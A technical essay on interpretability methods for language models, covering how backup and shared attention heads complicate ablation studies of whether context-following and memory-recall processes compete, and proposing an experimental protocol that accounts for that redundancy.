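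Two distinct processes can both have backups. One group of attention heads could copy answers from the prompt, another could recall facts, and each group could contain spares. Removing any one head might then change nothing, but removing all of the first group would stop the copying and leave recall intact.

A more modest conclusion is that redundancy only shows that a process isn't identical to particular heads. "Head C is the context-following process" would be false, but "the model has a context-following process, and C carried it out on this prompt" could still be true. This seems right, and it fits what biologists learned about degeneracy.

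But this position needs a rule for when two heads belong to the same process. If "context following" means whatever produces the prompt's answer, then every backup belongs to it by definition, and no experiment could count against the claim. A better rule would group heads by what they respond to. If the prompt said "Lima" instead of "Rome", a copying head and its backup should both switch to "Lima". A head that kept promoting "Rome" because Rome is a famous capital wouldn't be following the context, even though it would have supported the same answer in the original prompt.

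The third position is that redundancy leaves both questions open. Removing a few heads would change little whether the model has two processes with backups or one computation spread over many overlapping heads. Because a small effect is about equally likely in either case, it gives little reason to favor one account over the other.

This is compatible with the second position. Redundancy can refute a claim about one head without showing how many processes there are. Removals can still sometimes help to decide that question. Chater argues that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to uncover the structure of the mind, but that even a single dissociation can be a problem for particular models. For example, some single-network models of reading can't easily explain the patient who could read real words but not invented ones. A specific one-process account of overrides could similarly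 fail to predict a particular pattern of damage.

A single computation may produce double dissociations more often in language models than in patients, because researchers who study overrides search for the heads that most favour each answer. Bullinaria's argument about large networks concerns random damage. Even if one computation produces both answers, some of its heads will probably favour one answer more than the other, and removing them could push the output toward the other answer. Testing the chosen heads on new prompts would show that the effect isn't a coincidence, but not that the heads belong to separate processes.

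### Spare parts and shared parts

Shared components are a bigger problem than backup components for the claim that rival processes compete. For example, two hypothetical models could each give the context answer a logit of 3.0 and the memorised answer a logit of 2.0.

In the model with spares, one head supplies all 3.0 for the context answer and another supplies all 2.0 for the memorised answer. Each has its own backup that fully replaces it if it is missing. In the model with a shared head, that head adds 1.5 to each answer. A separate context head adds another 1.5 to the context answer, and a separate memory head adds 0.5 to the memorised one.

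| What a researcher removes | Spares: context | Spares: memory | Shared: context | Shared: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The main context head | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Every head that supports the context answer | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every head that supports the memorised answer | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With spares, removing one head shows nothing, but removing more eventually eliminates support for the context answer while support for the memorised answer stays at 2.0. With a shared head, removing more heads also reduces support for the memorised answer, which has lost three quarters of its support by the time the context answer has lost all of it.

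Two distinct processes can share a part. Both could use the information that the question asks for a capital and then diverge, and the "task heads" that interpret the question may be an example. Whether the processes count as distinct depends on how much they share and at what stage. If nearly all the support for both answers came from the same heads, "two processes" would be a misleading description of one computation with a small adjustment at the end. The heads that support different answers on different prompts raise a related difficulty, because a researcher can't assign them to either process in general.

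Shared parts are also easy to miss, because a part that supports both answers equally doesn't change the margin between them. A researcher who selects heads by their effect on the margin would find the separate context head and memory head but miss the shared one, so the two processes would look more distinct than they are.

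## Experiments that allow for redundancy

Backup components can make removing a component look harmless, and shared heads can make two processes look more separate than they are. Each precaution against these errors deals with one problem and may introduce another, so a good test of an override has to combine several precautions.

### A better replacement value

The simplest precaution is to choose carefully the value that replaces a component's output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zeros with averages when cutting a model down to the parts that one task needs. With zeros, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Zeroing a component that plays no part in the task can still disrupt a later component that does, by giving it an unusual input.

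Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, a method they call optimal ablation. They start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for example, amounts to using many different constants, and their average damage can't be lower than the best constant's.

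Using an optimised constant to hide information helped to locate memory recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored parts of the intact run to see which ones brought the fact back. When they hid the subject with an optimised constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. When they hid it with random noise, as earlier researchers had, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. The middle layers also appeared to contribute much less with the optimised constant than with noise.

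If a component still matters under optimal ablation, the damage is unlikely to come mainly from a badly chosen value. But optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair, and could increase it. The search minimises damage while later components can still respond, so it favours constants that let backups work well. It therefore measures whether the model could work without a head, not whether the head produced the answer. The constant could also carry part of the answer. If the model follows the context on every prompt in the set, the best constant may encode "follow the context", so the set should include prompts that the model answers from memory.

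Removing a component in steps gives more information than removing it all at once. As Ahmad and colleagues argue, the usual ablations disturb the model by uncontrolled amounts. Gong and colleagues reduced the outputs of the three name movers in GPT-2 small by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The outputs of the eight documented backups grew by an average of 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. These nearly equal steps are evidence against the backups switching on only after a complete loss, although an average over eight heads could hide one that does.

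### Holding later components fixed

Freezing later components, as path patching does, stops backups from responding. If a head still promotes "Rome" in such an experiment, the effect must come from its own output, however many backups it has.

But freezing also hides real dependence. The four heads that steer the name movers in GPT-2 small work almost entirely through later heads. Replacing the output of these four normally reverses the model's answer, but it would appear to do little if a researcher froze the name movers. In an override, a head that makes later heads search for a capital could seem to have little effect for the same reason. Freezing suppressors can also overstate a head's role, as in the invented France example.

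A compromise is to freeze only the suspected backups, but the size of the resulting loss doesn't show that these heads do the same job as the ones removed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, after the name movers were removed, freezing eight heads that aren't documented backups reduced the margin by 1.36, compared with 0.57 for the documented ones. Frozen suppressors that would otherwise have suppressed less may explain some of the larger loss.

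Freezing only the final normalisation is easier to justify, because it leaves attention heads and MLP layers free to respond.

### Removing groups and choosing controls

Joint ablation removes several possible substitutes at once but still lets the model respond. Gong and colleagues' measurements of the name task show why this helps. The first column of numbers in the table gives the sum of the drops in the margin from removing each head separately.

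| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group of heads looks unimportant while the other is in place. Removing more heads from one group would not have revealed the dependence between them, so it matters which heads are removed as well as how many.

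A large drop after a joint ablation could still come from general damage. Removing random sets of the same size is a useful but weak control, because most heads contribute little to any task. A better control set matches the chosen set in size and does about as much damage. For an override, this could mean finding heads whose removal disturbs predictions on unrelated text by a similar amount. If only the chosen set moves the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", general damage is a poor explanation.

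A larger drop in task performance isn't necessarily a better result. Gong and colleagues found that after they removed the name movers and the documented backups, the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts. When they removed eight heads chosen by a gradient method instead of the documented backups, the figure fell to 18%. Those eight heads clearly mattered, but removing them had a very different effect on the model's predictions from removing the documented backups.

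Even with good controls, a joint ablation shows only that the model depends on something in the group. It doesn't show which heads supplied the answer in the intact model or which ones would have replaced them.

### Searching for backups after a removal

Researchers can't remove a process together with its backups unless they know which heads the backups are. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation looks for them by asking which heads become more important after a known group has gone. For each candidate head, it compares four versions of the model:

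1. The intact model.
2. The model without the candidate.
3. The model without the known group.
4. The model without either.

The difference between the first two gives the candidate's effect while the known group is present. The difference between the last two gives its effect once the group is missing. To measure the size of an effect, Gong and colleagues use the whole vocabulary rather than one answer:

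size = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × (change in logit(t) − average change)²

Here p(t) is the token's probability in the intact model, and the average change uses the same probabilities as weights. This ignores any shift that is equal for all logits, since such a shift doesn't affect the output. The score is then

growth = size with the known group missing − size with the known group present

averaged over prompts.

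In the invented France example, head C copies "Rome", backup B replaces C's contribution once C is gone, component R recalls "Paris", and suppressor S subtracts part of what C wrote. The intact margin of "Rome" over "Paris" is +0.8, so "Rome" has a probability of about 0.69 if we ignore all other words. A change of d in one of the two logits then has a size of d² × 0.69 × 0.31.

| Candidate | Size with C present | Size with C missing | Growth |
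|---|---|---|---|
| Backup B | 0 | 0.86 | +0.86 |
| Recall component R | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Suppressor S | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |

B stands out even though removing it from the intact model changes nothing. R scores zero, as it should in a search for backups, because it matters equally in both cases.

Because the formula measures growth in the size of a contribution, the search is suited to heads that gain importance but can miss components that compensate by no longer opposing the right answer. Suppose a component contributes −2.0 to the right answer's logit in the intact model and +1.0 after the removal. It has made up 3.0 of the loss, but its growth is negative because its contribution has shrunk in size from 2.0 to 1.0. To find these components, researchers would also have to record the direction of each change.

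Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as the known group. The table lists the ROC-AUC of each ranking, which is the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| How heads were ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
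| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect only after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same comparison to the best gradient score, it reached 0.938. The result also held for zero, mean, resampled and random replacement values, with scores from 0.941 to 0.974. Freezing the scale of the normalisation layers raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. With the scale frozen, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative. Rescaling therefore didn't explain why the backups stood out.

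The most useful control tested whether any comparable disturbance would reveal the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in effect on the model's predictions. Starting from these groups, the method found the backups with an average score of about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, and a researcher who starts from the wrong group won't find them. Small mistakes in the starting group are less serious, as adding one irrelevant head to the name movers lowered the score to 0.92 and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

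Despite the 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups were in the method's top eight, and about six were in its top 20. Removing its top eight along with the name movers only roughly reproduced the effect of removing the real backups. On an average prompt, the two margins differed by 0.99, not a large improvement on the 1.24 for random heads. The match was better for the full set of predictions.

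Simpler methods also did well on this task. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name, without removing anything, scored 0.96. Ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers scored 0.93. So researchers can find these backups using information from the intact model if they already know what kind of head to look for. The growth score is more useful when they don't, which is probably the usual situation in a study of overrides.

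The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five heads using only the intact model. These heads attend to names and copy them but contribute little to the answer. The growth score for this set was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

Other models have no documented backups, so Gong and colleagues tested them differently. They removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight models, plus ten more heads chosen by one of several methods. The table shows how much removing all fourteen heads damaged the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, as a multiple of the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

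| Model | Growth in effect | Single ablation | Gradient method | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
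| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

The growth score beat random choice in all eight models, but no method was best in all of them. Averaged over model families, the gradient method was slightly better than the growth score (6.86 versus 6.70). Without Qwen, the growth score's average falls to 3.55. The test doesn't show that the extra heads were dormant, since removing heads that were already working would do damage too. It supports using the growth score to choose heads for a joint ablation, but it is much weaker evidence that the method finds hidden backups in general.

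### Correcting fast gradient estimates

Removing every component in turn can take too much computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change a replacement would make to a component's output by the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in that output would affect the result.

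Gradient-based estimates can miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to a logit directly, and later components respond by subtracting 2.5, so its total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the response by 20%, the estimated response is −3.0 and the head's estimated total effect is zero.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the calculation once for each layer, setting that layer's gradient to zero. They then add up the absolute values of the results and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the whole offsetting response in a 12-layer model comes from one layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, while the other 11 calculations give zero. The final estimate is 3.0/11, or about 0.27, which may be enough for a researcher to notice the head.

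A second correction deals with attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, but a full replacement might. Kramár and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the first correction identified three important neurons in Pythia-12B that the ordinary estimate had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

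The method is best used to produce a list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking each one with an ordinary replacement, which measures its total effect. If self-repair hides nearly all of that effect, the check will reject a head that the corrected estimate found. Researchers looking for hidden contributions should also check the head's direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a statistical test for components that the estimates missed, which works by replacing random groups of components. The test assumes that the effects of a group's members roughly add up, which is untrue when some members back up others. The gradient also can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup.

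### Inserting outputs and waking dormant pathways

Researchers can copy a head's output from one run into another instead of removing it. If inserting a head's output from a prompt about Rome makes the model answer "Rome" on a different prompt, that output is sufficient to produce the answer there. Removing a head like 9.9 can hide its importance because backup heads compensate. Copying its output can reveal that importance, but it doesn't show that the intact model needed the head.

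A more precise version copies only one direction within a component's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can make a component seem to carry information that the model doesn't normally get from it.

They explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

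The first unit contains the input but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and copies in the value from x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected first unit pushes the dormant second unit to a value it never normally takes. The result can therefore look like proof that the chosen direction carries the input, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce its output.

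Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They compared name-task sentences with the two names in opposite orders, and tried to transfer the information about order through the eighth MLP layer. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each replacement removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the replacement.

| What they copied from the other sentence | Reduction in the right name's lead |
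|---|---|
| Whole output of the MLP layer's neurons | −8% |
| One direction found by optimisation | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its mostly disconnected part | 127.5% |

Copying the whole layer slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying one direction within that layer removed nearly half of the lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part does nothing on its own. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same test.

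A study that transfers one direction should therefore also transfer the whole component, and repeat the test without the disconnected part. If the effect remains, a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation. The single direction that Minder and colleagues found for switching between context and memory is less vulnerable to this problem because it lies in the residual stream, not inside an MLP layer.

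The problem also affects claims about where facts are stored. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to an MLP layer's weights can make a model output a new fact by the same route. If such an edit changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that doesn't prove the model originally retrieved "Paris" from that layer.

### Comparing heads that overlap

Two proposed groups of heads may share members. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) dealt with this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a study of how models learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. One explanation relies on induction heads and another on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word".

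Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so any damage from removing the top induction heads might come from the ones that are also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each kind, sparing those that also ranked high on the other measure, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. Across 12 models, learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Without this separation, they would have overestimated the role of induction heads.

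The same design would suit memory heads and context heads. Pham and colleagues also got much cleaner results on invented biographies when they spared heads that supported both answers. But the spared heads may compensate for the removed ones, which would make the removed group look less important than it is. A fuller comparison would also remove the shared heads alone, and then each group together with the shared heads. If removing the context-only heads has an effect only once the shared heads are gone, the context-only and shared heads can substitute for each other.

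Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. So labeling the heads separately in a finished model doesn't show that the two mechanisms developed independently.

### A protocol for testing an override

These precautions can be combined into one test of whether memory recall and context following compete:

1. Name both processes before running the test, and state what each should respond to. Context heads should switch from "Rome" to "Lima" when the prompt does, and memory heads should switch from "Paris" to "Berlin" when the question is about Germany. Choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.
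2. Remove the heads of one process, search for heads that have become more important, and remove those too if they respond to the same information. Do the same separately for the other process. Compare each removal with groups matched for size and general damage, and repeat it with a second replacement value.
3. Measure the logits of both answers separately, with the normalisation frozen. Also record the average logit of other capitals, because a shift that affects every capital equally says nothing about either process.
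4. Test the crossed pattern. Removing context following should lower "Rome" and leave "Paris" mostly unchanged, while removing memory recall should do the reverse.
5. Repeat the test with different wordings, kinds of conflict and models.

The invented France example passes the fourth step if a researcher removes C and B together and removes R separately. The suppressor S belongs to neither group because it only responds to what C copied.

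If removing either group weakens support for both answers, the two processes share too much for the rival account to work well. If neither removal has much effect, the search may have missed some backups. If each removal clearly weakens a different answer and largely spares the other, the result would support two separable sets of components, though this double dissociation can't show on its own that "recall" and "context following" are the right names for them.

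The five main studies that removed or rescaled heads each meet some of these steps.

| Study | Heads changed, and treatment of backups | How both answers were measured | Crossed pattern | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One head at a time | Share of each answer | Not tested separately | Capitals; the same setting failed on other facts |
| Ortu and colleagues | Two suppressors that partly replace each other | Both logits in the intact model, shares afterwards | Not tested | Many kinds of facts, two models |
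| Jin and colleagues | About 5% of heads, no search for backups | Share of each answer | Partly: each removal favoured the other answer | Four relations, eight models |
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Up to 100 heads, no search for backups | Words from the true answer or the passage | Tested with and without a passage; held in one direction | Search questions, three models |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Groups of heads, no search for backups | Share of answers that flipped | Strong in one direction in all five models; weaker and less consistent in the other | Two sets of images, five models |

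All five name two sources for the answer, so they meet at least part of the first step. Jin and colleagues also took heads chosen on capitals and tested them on other relations. Lietzow and colleagues checked how much their choice of heads depended on the particular images by repeating the selection on four fifths of them, and got exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 attempts.

Lietzow and colleagues come closest to the full protocol. They copied head outputs in both directions, removed the heads as a group, and used a second selection method to look for heads that carry the image's colour. They also identify a missing experiment, which would pair each question (the colour in this image or the usual colour) with each image (normal or recoloured) and test whether the heads matter more in the conflict than the separate effects of question and image would predict. This would help distinguish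 heads that resolve a conflict from heads that only read the question.

None of the five fully meets the second step, and none reports how each removal changed the two logits separately. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models of this size. With 48 prompts and one GPU, Gong and colleagues' search over all heads took about six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.
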